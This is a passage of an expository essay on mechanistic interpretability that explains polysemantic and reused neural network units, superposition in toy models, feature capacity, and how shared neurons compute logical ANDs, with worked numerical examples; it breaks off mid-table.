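# Network-level constraints and the explanation of neural network units that serve several functions

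## What it means for a unit to have several functions

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, often ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero. Training sets the weights, and nobody specifies beforehand what any particular neuron is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out afterwards.

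In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied what makes individual neurons fire in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. After thousands of hours, they came to think that a typical neuron has an explanation a person can follow. Neuron 4e:55 is harder to explain because it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share a hidden feature, such as two shiny round spots side by side, they used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step so that the neuron fires more. The resulting images contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no subtle property common to all of them.

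A unit that responds strongly to several unrelated kinds of input is polysemantic. This also makes its connections to other units hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Perhaps neuron 4e:55 just combines three separable functions, and a better choice of parts would give each its own explanation, but it may also be impossible to explain the neuron fully without mentioning the rest of the network.

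### Activations, features and circuits

A neuron's activation is the number it outputs on a given input. The activations of a layer of d neurons define a point in a d-dimensional activation space, with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons. Each neuron corresponds to the direction along its own axis.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear, and researchers usually model it as a direction. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several different objects that are called features, including individual neurons and the nodes of circuits. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that a feature's activation both predict the presence of a concept and have a causal bearing on it. They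 add that people need not have a word for the concept.

Most current language models are transformers, which contain two further kinds of unit. An attention head carries information from one position in the text to another. An MLP block is a layer of neurons that follows attention and transforms the information at each position. Heads and blocks add their output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Here, "unit" means any part built into the architecture, whether a neuron, a head or an MLP block.

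A circuit is a small subgraph of units or features and their connections that researchers think is responsible for a particular behaviour. In InceptionV1, for example, a car detector has strong connections from window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and from wheel detectors in the lower part. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change, so an explanation of the circuit can be refuted.

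Two interventions supply most of the causal evidence. Ablation removes a part's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average. Patching replaces an activation with the value it had on another input. In both cases the experimenter measures some aspect of performance, M, and computes

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the altered activation).

A part is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything outside the part receives substitute values. With these tools one can define a reused unit: a unit that contributes causally to several tasks, whether or not it does the same thing in each. Polysemantic units and reused units overlap, but the evidence differs. An observer finds the former by looking at inputs and the latter by intervening. (Barez and colleagues fold the two together and call a neuron polysemantic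 only if interventions on it also influence behaviour associated with both concepts.)

### Three situations that look alike

Olah and colleagues found the car detector just described, a neuron devoted to cars, in a middle layer of InceptionV1. In the next layer, the weights spread the car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. This is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues suggest that superposition saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs do not appear together. When they do, a reading of one feature picks up some of the other, an error called interference.

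A neuron can look just as mixed without any superposition. Take a layer of two neurons and two features, whose strengths on a given input are a and b. Suppose the first feature lies along (1, 1)/√2 and the second along (1, −1)/√2, so that both stand at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Then

neuron 1 = (a + b)/√2
neuron 2 = (a − b)/√2.

An input with only the first feature (a = 1, b = 0) gives activations of 0.71 and 0.71. An input with only the second gives 0.71 and −0.71. Both neurons respond equally strongly to both features, and someone who studied neuron 1 alone would report another cat-and-car neuron. But the next layer can still recover each feature exactly, because the two features' directions are perpendicular. The sum of the two activations divided by √2 is a, whatever the value of b, and their difference divided by √2 is b. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each feature its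 own axis. No rotation can do this for three features in the same plane, because there are only two axes.

Ablating a neuron does not show whether a layer is crowded or merely rotated. If an experimenter sets neuron 1 to zero while only the first feature is present, the next layer receives 0 and 0.71. It then computes 0.5 for the first feature, half its original strength, and −0.5 for the second, which is absent. From this result alone, the experimenter would conclude that neuron 1 serves both features. By contrast, removing the activation along the first feature's direction deletes a and leaves b unchanged.

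A rotation is more likely in some parts of a network than in others. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out the neuron axes, so features may lie along any direction. Inside an MLP block, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so the axes matter. If ReLU is applied to the example, the next layer no longer recovers the features correctly. The second feature alone now gives 0.71 and 0, from which the next layer computes 0.5 for each feature. This is a reason to expect features to line up with neurons in such layers, but it does not guarantee that they will. For example, a network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, which requires neurons that respond to x and y together. Barez and colleagues also cite a finding by Lecomte and others that polysemantic neurons can arise even when the features do not outnumber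 the neurons. They conclude that observing polysemantic neurons does not establish superposition as the cause.

The last case that can be mistaken for a unit with several functions is a unit with one function that is used in many contexts. Some attention heads in language models, called induction heads, are an example. When the text so far has the form A B C A B, an induction head attends to C, the token that followed the earlier B, and makes C more likely as the next prediction. It does this whether the letters stand for surnames, chess moves or lines of code. The texts on which such a head is most active may have no topic in common, and ablating it may impair several tasks, but the head performs the same operation each time, and that operation can be described in one sentence.

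Vision models have a milder form of this. InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two mirrored pathways, which inhibit each other over three layers and then converge on neurons that respond to either. Olah and colleagues call such neurons multifaceted and treat polysemantic neurons as the special case in which the facets do not belong together. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on an observer's sense of what belongs together. A network's concepts need not be human ones, so facets that seem unrelated may sometimes be related in a way nobody has noticed yet.

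### When a unit counts as monosemantic

The opposite of a polysemantic unit is a monosemantic one, a unit with a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from 2026, collects five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit qualifies:

- it fires on a coherent set of inputs;
- it reliably detects a particular concept;
- its behaviour has a short description in ordinary language;
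- it plays a single causal role in the computation;
- it cannot be split into smaller components.

A unit can pass one of these tests and fail another. An induction head fails the test of coherent inputs, at least if coherence means a shared topic, but it does well on short description and single causal role. Suppose instead that a neuron fires only on French text, and later layers use it both to choose French words and to decide how to write dates. This neuron has coherent inputs and a two-word description, but it fails the test of single causal role because it has two.

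Even a precise version of a single criterion can give odd results. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) studies small artificial networks in which every feature is known because the experimenters built the data. It scores a neuron by dividing its strongest response to any one feature by the sum of its positive responses to all features. A neuron that fires for only one feature scores 1, and one that fires equally for three scores a third. The paper counts a neuron as monosemantic above 0.999 and describes the exact threshold as arbitrary. Of the two rotated neurons, neuron 1 responds with 0.71 to both features and scores 0.5. Neuron 2 responds with 0.71 and −0.71 and scores 1, because the formula leaves out negative responses. Leaving them out makes sense in a ReLU network, where a negative sum means an inactive neuron, but in the rotated layer it gives a perfect score to one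 of two equally mixed neurons.

A neuron that fires at every cat face is still a poor cat detector if it also fires at cars. *A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models* sets a stricter standard, under which an interpretation of a unit must show completeness, falsifiability and relevance. It tests for all three with ablations, synthetic stimuli, natural images and changes to the input. Five colour-selective units in three vision models meet the standard. Some single units therefore pass demanding tests, but five is a small number and colour is one of the simplest properties of an image.

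The test of short description is the one that researchers most often automate. One language model is given examples on which a unit fires strongly and writes a description, and a second model uses the description to predict the unit's activity on fresh text. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out how this can fail for sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a much larger set of candidate features, few of them active at a time. A candidate might fire on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01 per cent of all tokens. A random sample of fresh text will probably contain neither, so the test would not reveal that the description "Socrates" leaves out the second meaning.

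Indivisibility is perhaps the hardest criterion to define, because one can nearly always divide further. *DUNE* (2026) presents a method that splits a unit in a vision model into subunits, each connected to its own group of earlier units. The subunits' combined activation exactly equals the original unit's. This method might well divide the dog-head neuron into a left-facing and a right-facing part. Whether those count as two features depends on what one wants to explain. The split explains how the network copes with orientation, but it adds needless detail to an account of how the network recognises dogs. The smallest parts also need not match human categories. In the three models that *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) examines, combinations of learned elementary units agree with human categories substantially better than the best single unit does.

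*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* proposes sorting the criteria into three groups. It treats some as inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic and others as properties that are convenient for human readers. It takes two to define monosemanticity: the unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and dividing it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of grain. The qualification about grain deals with the dog-head neuron, but it also means that whether a unit counts as monosemantic depends partly on what the investigator wants to explain.

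### What an explanation has to answer

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat a scientific explanation as an answer to a "why" question. They define mechanistic interpretability as the production of explanations that are model-level (about the network itself), ontic (about things really present in it), causal-mechanistic (about the steps that lead from input to output) and falsifiable. On their view, an explanation must predict the right outputs through intermediate steps that match the network's own. Such an explanation contains much more than a label for a neuron. For a unit like 4e:55, the question "what does it do?" combines at least four separate requests.

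A unit's function can mean what the unit responds to. Example images and feature visualisation help identify this, and for neuron 4e:55 they show cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Function can also mean which later units use the unit's output and to what effect. Knowing what a neuron responds to does not settle this, because later layers might use 4e:55 to detect cats and cancel out its response to cars.

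Someone may also want to know why these functions share a unit. Tracing through the finished network may not reveal this, since the reason may lie in the size of the layer, the statistics of the training images or chance events during training. The last request is practical: what would an intervention change? An engineer who wants to delete the car response needs to know how that would affect the response to cats. The ablation in the rotated layer shows how much the answer can differ from the answers to the other requests, because removing neuron 1 produced a negative amount of a feature that was absent from the input.

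The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing any information-processing machine: the goal of the computation, the algorithm, and the physical implementation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that a neural network's implementation is fully known, down to every weight. The four requests mostly concern the goal and the algorithm, and knowing every weight is not by itself enough to answer them.

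### Three readings of "network-level constraint"

Much work on sparse autoencoders assumes that the parts a good analysis finds will stand for features that a person can interpret in isolation. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* calls this the monosemanticity assumption. People who say that a network-level constraint also belongs in the explanation doubt that these features can be interpreted in isolation, but they can mean three different things.

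A network-level constraint may be a resource limit. A layer has a fixed width, most features are absent from most inputs, and training rewards low error. These conditions can cause features to share units. A limit of this kind acts during training and helps explain why the functions share a unit. It is compatible with the view that, after training, one can separate the features and explain each by itself.

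They may mean the network state, which is the activity of the rest of the network on a given input. In the rotated layer, an activation of 0.71 in neuron 1 could indicate either feature, and the sign of neuron 2 shows which. This dependence is weak, because neuron 1 passes the same amount to the next layer in both cases and only its interpretation varies. The dependence is stronger when the rest of the network changes what the unit's output does. If a later attention head attends to a position in one text but not in another, the same output from a unit at that position reaches the prediction only in the first text. Network state therefore matters for what a unit responds to, what its output does and what an intervention would change.

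People may also use "network-level constraint" to mean a whole-network requirement, which is a condition on the explanation. Any attempt to replace units with better parts is a decomposition, which divides the network's activations or weights into parts that people can study separately. Zhang and Wang stress that monosemanticity is a local property, checked one feature at a time, and that a set of monosemantic features may still be a bad set. They also ask that the set cover all the concepts that matter, contain no duplicates or features that never fire, and use only a few features on any one input. Other requirements concern the weights, or agreement between layers. Dividing neuron 4e:55 into a cat-face part, a car part and a leg part may look perfect at that neuron and still fail such a requirement, for instance because none of the parts chosen for the next layer uses the car signal.

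## How limited width and training make features share units

When Olah and colleagues suggested that superposition saves neurons, they could not test when the saving is worth the errors, because nobody has a complete list of the features in InceptionV1. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided the problem by building a network so small that the experimenter chooses every feature. Most later theory about shared neurons starts from this toy model. It receives a list x of n numbers, each of which gives the strength of one feature. It passes them through a hidden layer of only m neurons and has to return the original list:

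h = Wx
output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column w_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. The hidden activations h are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Multiplying h by the transposed matrix Wᵀ estimates each feature's strength as the dot product of h with that feature's direction, and the bias b adds a constant to each estimate. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between input and output, with each feature's error weighted by an importance that the experimenter sets. The experimenter also sets the sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from a given input. A feature that is present has a random strength between 0 and 1.

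### Two features in one neuron

With W = [1, −1] and b = 0, one hidden neuron can store two features by using positive values for one and negative values for the other. Its activation h is the first feature minus the second. For the input (0.8, 0), h is 0.8 and Wᵀh is (0.8, −0.8). ReLU turns the negative number into zero, so the output is (0.8, 0), the same as the input. For the input (0, 0.5), h is −0.5 and the output is (0, 0.5), which also matches the input.

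This fails when both features are present. The input (0.8, 0.5) gives h = 0.3 and the output (0.3, 0), so the first feature loses more than half its strength and the second disappears. No other way of reading h could reliably recover both features, because the input (0.3, 0) also gives h = 0.3.

How much this matters depends on how often the two features coincide. If each is present independently on a fraction p of inputs, they coincide on p² of them. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the average squared error for features that are always either 0 or 1. Sharing the neuron gives an error of 2p², because both readings are wrong whenever both features are present. Reserving the neuron for the first feature and always outputting zero for the second gives an error of p. For p = 0.1 the two errors are 0.02 and 0.1, and for p = 0.01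 they are 0.0002 and 0.01. Sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below a half. This comparison slightly favors sharing, because a network that drops the second feature could output its average instead of zero. That reduces the error from dropping it to p − p², and sharing then gives the lower error only when p is below a third.

The ReLU is essential because a linear decoder can only multiply h by a constant and add another, so it cannot ignore the negative values of h that come from the second feature when it reads the first. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear decoder explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. The ReLU decoder explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which is 89 per cent at p = 0.1 and 99 per cent at p = 0.01. Researchers look for features with linear probes, which are linear decoders trained to detect a named property. A probe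 can therefore score badly on a feature that the network stores and can recover quite accurately.

Elhage and colleagues trace the difference to two competing terms in the loss. For a linear network the loss behaves like

Σ_i I_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (w_i · w_j)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i. The left-hand sum is the cost of failing to represent features, and the right-hand sum is interference. With both importances equal to 1, W = [1, 0] drops the second feature and costs 1 + 0 = 1. W = [1, −1] keeps both and costs 0 + 2 = 2. A linear network therefore never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. With a ReLU, and with one feature present at full strength, each overlap w_i · w_j counts only if it remains positive after the bias. The overlap in the example is −1, so it costs nothing. Keeping both features now costs 0 and dropping one still costs 1.

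### Interference and capacity

With more neurons, features can be arranged in more ways, but they can also interfere in more ways. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. Red, green and blue are represented by three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Each pair has an overlap of −1/2, which ReLU removes, so the network perfectly recovers any colour that appears alone. But the three directions add up to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three doesn't change the activations. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) therefore produces the same activations as a salmon pink with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3). The plane can represent colours unambiguously only if at most two of the three are ever present together.

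Five features in a plane can form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31. Because this overlap is positive, ReLU alone does not remove it, but a negative bias can. If every direction has a squared length of 1.45 and every bias is −0.45, a single feature at full strength comes back as 1 and its neighbours come back as 0. However, a single feature at half strength comes back as 0.28 instead of 0.5. The bias removes false readings but also shrinks true ones, so training has to balance these two effects.

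Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much room each feature gets. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = |w_i|⁴ / Σ_j (w_i · w_j)²

where the sum includes j = i. Capacity is 1 if the feature's direction is perpendicular to all the others, and it falls as other directions overlap with it. A feature that the layer does not represent has capacity 0. The capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than its width. In the example W = [1, −1], each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and the two add up to 1, the number of neurons. In a pentagon of unit-length directions, each feature has two neighbours with squared overlaps of 0.095 and two more distant features with squared overlaps of 0.655. Its capacity is 1/(1 + 0.19 + 1.31) = 0.4, and five times 0.4 is 2, again the number of neurons.

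Capacity measures how crowded a layer is, which can differ from how mixed its neurons look. In a layer of two neurons, two perpendicular features at 45 degrees to the neuron axes each have a capacity of 1, although both neurons respond to both features. A layer can also waste capacity. If the two features lie along the same direction, each has a capacity of 1/2, and one dimension goes unused.

Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of n(n − m)/m on the sum of squared overlaps between n unit-length directions in m dimensions, counting each pair in both orders. For five features in a plane this is 7.5, and the regular pentagon attains it. Rearranging the features can spread the interference more evenly or concentrate it on a few of them, but it cannot reduce the total below this bound.

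A feature's capacity therefore depends on the whole layer. It can fall while the feature's own direction stays the same, because training has moved another feature's direction closer. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for the toy model in *Spectral Superposition*. When the capacities use up the full width, every feature lies in one of several mutually perpendicular subspaces and interferes only with features in the same subspace. A researcher who knew these subspaces could analyse each separately, but finding them requires knowing all the features' directions.

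### How importance and sparsity divide the width

Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a limited amount to be allocated among features. At the minimum of the loss, a little extra capacity reduces the loss by the same amount, λ, for every feature that shares a dimension. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would still reduce the loss by more than λ when the feature already has nearly all of one. It gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less than λ. This argument barely depends on the details of the network, but it does not determine where the boundaries between these cases lie.

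To find them, Scherlis and colleagues solve a model whose neurons square their inputs and whose target is Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. The answer depends on the kurtosis k, the average fourth power of a feature after scaling it to mean 0 and variance 1. Rare features have high kurtosis. For example, a feature that is absent on most inputs and otherwise equally likely to be positive or negative, always with the same magnitude, has k = 1/p. If k is above 3, the best capacity is

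C_i = ((k − 1)/(k − 3)) · (v_i/λ) − 2/(k − 3)

with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. If k is 3 or less, no feature shares.

Suppose there are two neurons and three features with importances 4, 2 and 1, each present on a tenth of inputs, so that k = 10. The capacities must add up to 2, which makes λ about 2.45. The most important feature then gets a whole dimension, and the other two share the second dimension with capacities of 0.76 and 0.24. If each feature is instead present on half the inputs, k is 2. The two most important features then get a dimension each, and the third gets none. The threshold of 3 is specific to this model, and Shi and colleagues caution against applying it to other models without checking the assumptions.

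Elhage and colleagues observed similar behaviour in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden neurons on five features of different importance. When all the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones along perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs and dropped only the least important. At 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. In a larger network, with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden neurons, each stored feature took up close to half a dimension on average over a wide range of sparsity, because the features formed opposite pairs.

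The arrangement of features can change abruptly. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues started with five equal features arranged in a regular pentagon and made one rarer. Its neighbours moved towards it, and it occupied less of the plane. When it was about two and a half times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switched to two opposite pairs made up of the other four features, and the network no longer represented the rare one. So changing how often one feature occurs can alter the directions of all the others.

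The list of possible outcomes is probably incomplete, even for two features and one neuron. Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss for three candidates: keeping the first feature, keeping the second, or storing them as opposites. Shi and colleagues cite a published comment by Tom McGrath, who found another through an exact calculation without a bias. When both features are important and usually present, W can approach [0.71, 0.71], and the network then returns the average of the two features for each of them. The features still share the neuron, but no decoder could separate them afterwards.

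### What happens as the layer gets wider

If a shortage of neurons causes sharing, adding neurons should reduce it. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, tested this in the toy model with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, of which an average of 50 were active per input. They trained networks of different widths and counted the features whose directions had appreciable length.

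In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of normal length and the other with directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the groups. As the width grew, the network represented more features, until at a critical width it represented all of them. At every width that Guo and colleagues tested, the network represented more features than it had neurons, and the number of features per neuron was greatest near the critical width. A wider layer therefore does not always reduce sharing, because the extra width first lets the network represent features it had left out, and each feature gets more space only after all of them are represented.

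For a large layer with sparse features, Guo and colleagues find that the critical width grows like

Ē · log(n/Ē)

where Ē is the average number of active features and n the total. For 50 active features out of 10,000 this comes to about 265, although the true width also includes a constant that depends on how much the features' strengths vary. Doubling the number of active features raises the expression to about 460, whereas doubling the total number raises it only to about 300. How many things happen at once matters much more than how many things could happen. If some features are more frequent than others, the network takes in the frequent ones first and needs a greater width to represent them all, but its loss is lower.

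Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a compatible result. They assume each feature is either on or off, and require only that the output be positive for exactly the features that are present. With well-spread directions and randomly chosen active features, a layer of d neurons representing n features succeeds with high probability when the expected number of active features is up to the order of d/log n. If the layer must succeed for every possible combination of active features, the limit for the most evenly spaced directions they study is of the order of √d. With 10,000 neurons and a million features, and ignoring constants, these figures are about 700 and 100 active features. Superposition works well on typical inputs partly because the worst combinations are rare.

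An attacker can choose inputs that produce those combinations. Elhage and colleagues found that the toy model became more than three times as vulnerable to small, carefully constructed input changes as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Stevinson and others on artificial classification tasks. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as classes, the learned directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Shi and colleagues regard these controlled cases as evidence that overlap can cause this vulnerability, but not that it is the usual cause in large networks.

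Width also affects how well a model performs. Neural scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as researchers increase its size, data or computing budget. According to Shi and colleagues, Liu and others proposed that interference accounts for part of this pattern. The squared overlap of two random directions in m dimensions is 1/m on average, so the loss from interference should fall in proportion to 1/m. In openly available language models, Liu and others found that the relevant part of the loss fell as width to the power −0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04, which is close to the predicted −1. However, the analysis treats each token as a feature and examines only the last layer, which turns activations into scores for the next token, so it provides no direct evidence about neurons in earlier layers.

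Guo and colleagues limit the proposal further, because their loss falls as 1/m only above the critical width. Below that width, most of the loss comes from features the network does not represent, and extra width helps little. Liu and others also found a different exponent in the toy model when feature frequencies were unequal enough. An exponent near −1 in a real model is therefore consistent with interference, but a stronger test would vary the feature frequencies and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

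Engineers who add width under a fixed parameter budget have to give up depth. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, trained 152 shapes of small language models with 0.3 to 50 million parameters. They scored each model on how strongly its output reacts to small changes in the input and how much the reactions to different parts of the input overlap. In models with 10 million parameters or more, shapes with lower loss also had lower scores, with correlations of at least 0.95 within each budget. At 1 and 1.6 million parameters, the correlations were slightly negative. The best depth grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.46, which implies that the best width grew much more slowly.

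This measure does not count shared features, however. Sun and colleagues also applied it to the toy model while varying the amount of training data, and it rose and fell with the loss. With the most data, the network's loss was 0.9932, slightly worse than the 0.9924 of a predictor that ignored its input and always returned the average training example. In that case, a low score and a low loss did not indicate that the network had learned a good set of features.

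### Sharing without a shortage

Shi and colleagues describe how the polysemantic neurons that Lecomte and others found can arise even when a network has enough neurons. Training starts from random weights, so several features may by chance start out slightly more strongly associated with the same neuron than with others. Noise during training, or a penalty that favours few non-zero weights, can then preserve this overlap. Lecomte and others call this incidental polysemanticity.

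Such coincidences happen easily. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, each of the 4,950 pairs of features would have a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron. About five pairs would share one, while some 900 neurons stayed free. If two features that share a neuron rarely occur together and have weights of opposite sign, the neuron works like W = [1, −1] and makes few errors, so training puts little pressure on them to separate.

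Extra width should eventually reduce sharing caused by too few dimensions, but two features that share a neuron by accident may still share it in a wide layer unless the starting weights, the penalty or the noise also change. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet measured how much a shortage of dimensions, rotated directions and redundancy due to training noise each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model. A shortage of dimensions is a proven cause in toy models and a plausible one in large networks, where it may be one of several.

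### Changing the pressures during training

Researchers can also change how a network is trained and test whether this affects how features share units. One direct way is to restrict the connections through weight-sparse training, in which most weights are zero. Barez and colleagues list this among the methods that build interpretability into a network from the start. A neuron that receives input from only a few others has fewer opportunities to mix unrelated features, but a network with fewer connections can also do less.

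Shi and colleagues report that Kong and others split each neuron into several neurons with fewer connections each, which made the layer wider but kept the number of non-zero weights the same. On symbolic tasks with true-or-false inputs, this reduced measures of polysemanticity and improved accuracy, and it helped most where each neuron had the most features to handle. The same change improved image classifiers. This is good evidence that crowding harms performance and that width relieves it without extra weights, although a wider layer has more activations to compute and store. Shi and colleagues describe no experiments on large language models, so it remains uncertain how much would carry over to them.

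Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their neurons on each input, would contain less superposition, because a dedicated neuron uses little computation while it is switched off. Shi and colleagues looked for a direct test of this prediction and found none.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) replaces the ordinary activations in the feed-forward layers (the MLP blocks) with pairs of numbers A and B, each between 0 and 1. The layer passes on A × B, which is high when both are close to 1, and A × (1 − B), which is high when A is close to 1 and B is close to 0. This change doesn't alter the number of parameters in the layer. Oskin also adds a training penalty, v(1 − v), which is lowest when a value v is close to 0 or 1.

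The penalty can be zero even for a useless unit. If μ is the average of v over all inputs, the average penalty is μ(1 − μ) minus the variance of v. This is zero for a useful detector that is 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest (0.25 − 0.25), and also for a useless unit that is always 1 (0 − 0). Training tended to produce the useless units because they were easier to reach, and the quality of the model collapsed. Oskin solved this by requiring each unit to vary by a minimum amount.

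In the resulting model, 78 per cent of the values A and B in the feed-forward layers counted as legible, meaning close to 0 or 1 and dependent on the input, as did half of the corresponding values in the attention heads. Oskin reports that quality matched a conventional model. But a legible value can still be polysemantic, so the 78 per cent is not a count of units with a single meaning. A unit that switches cleanly on for both cats and cars would count as legible, and Oskin notes that superposition can make a clean detector fire on an incoherent set of tokens. Abstract concepts also remained spread over many units, increasingly so in deeper layers.

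In a further experiment, Oskin penalised units for being active at the same time, which discourages the network from building several concepts out of the same parts. One concept that had involved 562 units came to occupy a single unit that could be edited by itself. Oskin reports no loss of quality. If so, the network did not need all of its original reuse to perform as well as it did, and some of that reuse came from the training objective rather than a lack of room. But no one has measured whether the penalty weakens the model's ability to combine familiar concepts in unfamiliar ways, which is where reusable parts should help most.

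Weight decay, a more common way to influence training, penalises large weights. This can encourage features to share neurons, although one might expect it to reduce superposition by making the network store fewer features. Suppose that two features always have the same strength a. If each has its own neuron, with weight 1, the squared weights add up to 2. If both use one neuron with weights of 0.71, the neuron's activation h is 1.41a and each output is 0.71 × 1.41a = a. The outputs are equally accurate, but the squared weights add up to 1. Weight decay therefore favours the shared neuron even when another one is free.

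Shi and colleagues describe a study by Prieto and others that found something similar in trained toy models. When features were correlated, either a narrow layer or weight decay led the models to arrange them in clusters and cycles, in which related features helped to reconstruct each other. Weight decay therefore affects superposition, but whether it increases or decreases sharing depends on which features tend to occur together.

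### Which features end up in the same unit

In the toy model, width, importance and sparsity largely determine how much sharing to expect, but predicting which features will share requires more information, above all about which ones occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden neurons on four features in two pairs. If the features in a pair always occurred together, the network made their directions perpendicular. If they never occurred together, it gave them opposite directions, which makes sense because features that are never active together can't cancel each other out. With three pairs of features that always occurred together, there was no room to make each pair perpendicular, so the network placed the two features in each pair side by side. When the features were less sparse, it merged the two features in each pair into one.

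The same tendency appeared in a larger network with 10 hidden neurons and two sets of 10 features, where all the features in a set were present or absent together. The network represented the features within each set in almost perpendicular directions, but the two sets overlapped. Anyone who studied the network only on inputs from one set would find hardly any superposition.

A shared subspace can also reflect a relationship that the network uses. Ivanov and colleagues note that the days of the week may lie together because their order matters, whereas marine biology and abstract algebra may share dimensions only because they rarely appear in the same text. Limited width explains the second example much better than the first. Separating the days into seven unrelated features would remove the overlap but also discard information about how the network represents a week.

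Even a complete account of the directions would not determine what a given neuron responds to. Turning all the directions in the toy model by the same angle leaves every overlap, and therefore every output, unchanged. In the pentagon with its first feature along the axis of neuron 1, the weights of the five features on that neuron are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. After a turn of 18 degrees they are 0.95, 0, −0.95, −0.59 and 0.59, so the neuron no longer responds to the second feature and responds almost twice as strongly to the fifth. A ReLU on the hidden neurons would rule out most such turns, but chance in the starting weights could still affect what each neuron responds to, as incidental polysemanticity shows. Chance also seems to decide which features a narrow network drops in the experiments of Guo and colleagues, where all the features were statistically identical.

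The theory only partly explains neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Cats and cars seldom appear in the same place in a photograph, which makes them good candidates for sharing a unit, but the same is true of thousands of other pairs. Cat faces and cat legs often appear together. The toy model would keep them apart if it had room and place them side by side if it did not, so the theory fits either outcome unless one knows how crowded the layer is. Explaining why this neuron responds to cars and not, for instance, to boats would require the statistics of the training images and probably the starting weights as well.

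## How shared neurons compute several outputs

In the toy model of storage, the network only has to return the numbers it received. A middle layer of a real network also has to produce new features, such as "a window above a wheel" from "window" and "wheel". This is harder with shared neurons, because interference can produce a combination that is not in the input.

Shi and colleagues describe an early experiment in which Elhage and others trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. Without sharing, this takes two neurons per input, ReLU(x) for positive values and ReLU(−x) for negative ones. When the inputs were sparse and neurons were scarce, the network shared neurons among inputs. When some neurons wrongly excited an unrelated output, another neuron inhibited that output, and the output's ReLU removed what was left.

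### One neuron for many pairs

Most of the theory uses a simpler operation, the logical AND. If x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, then

ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

is 1 when both are 1, and 0 otherwise. With one such neuron per pair, every neuron has a single meaning, but the number of neurons grows quickly: 100 inputs form 4,950 pairs, and 1,000 inputs form 499,500.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives each neuron a larger set of inputs. A neuron computing ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 1) fires when at least two of its three inputs are active. It therefore responds to three different pairs, and identifying which pair is present requires the outputs of several neurons.

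Take four inputs and four neurons, each of which reads a different set of three inputs. Two of the neurons read both x1 and x2, and the average of their activations serves as the reading for x1 AND x2. The same rule gives a reading for each of the other five pairs:

| Pair | Reading when x1 and x2 are active | Reading when x1, x2 and x3 are active |
|---|---|---|
| x1 AND x2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| x1 AND x3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
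| x2 AND x3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| x1 AND x4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x2 AND x4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x3 AND x4 | 0 | 1 |

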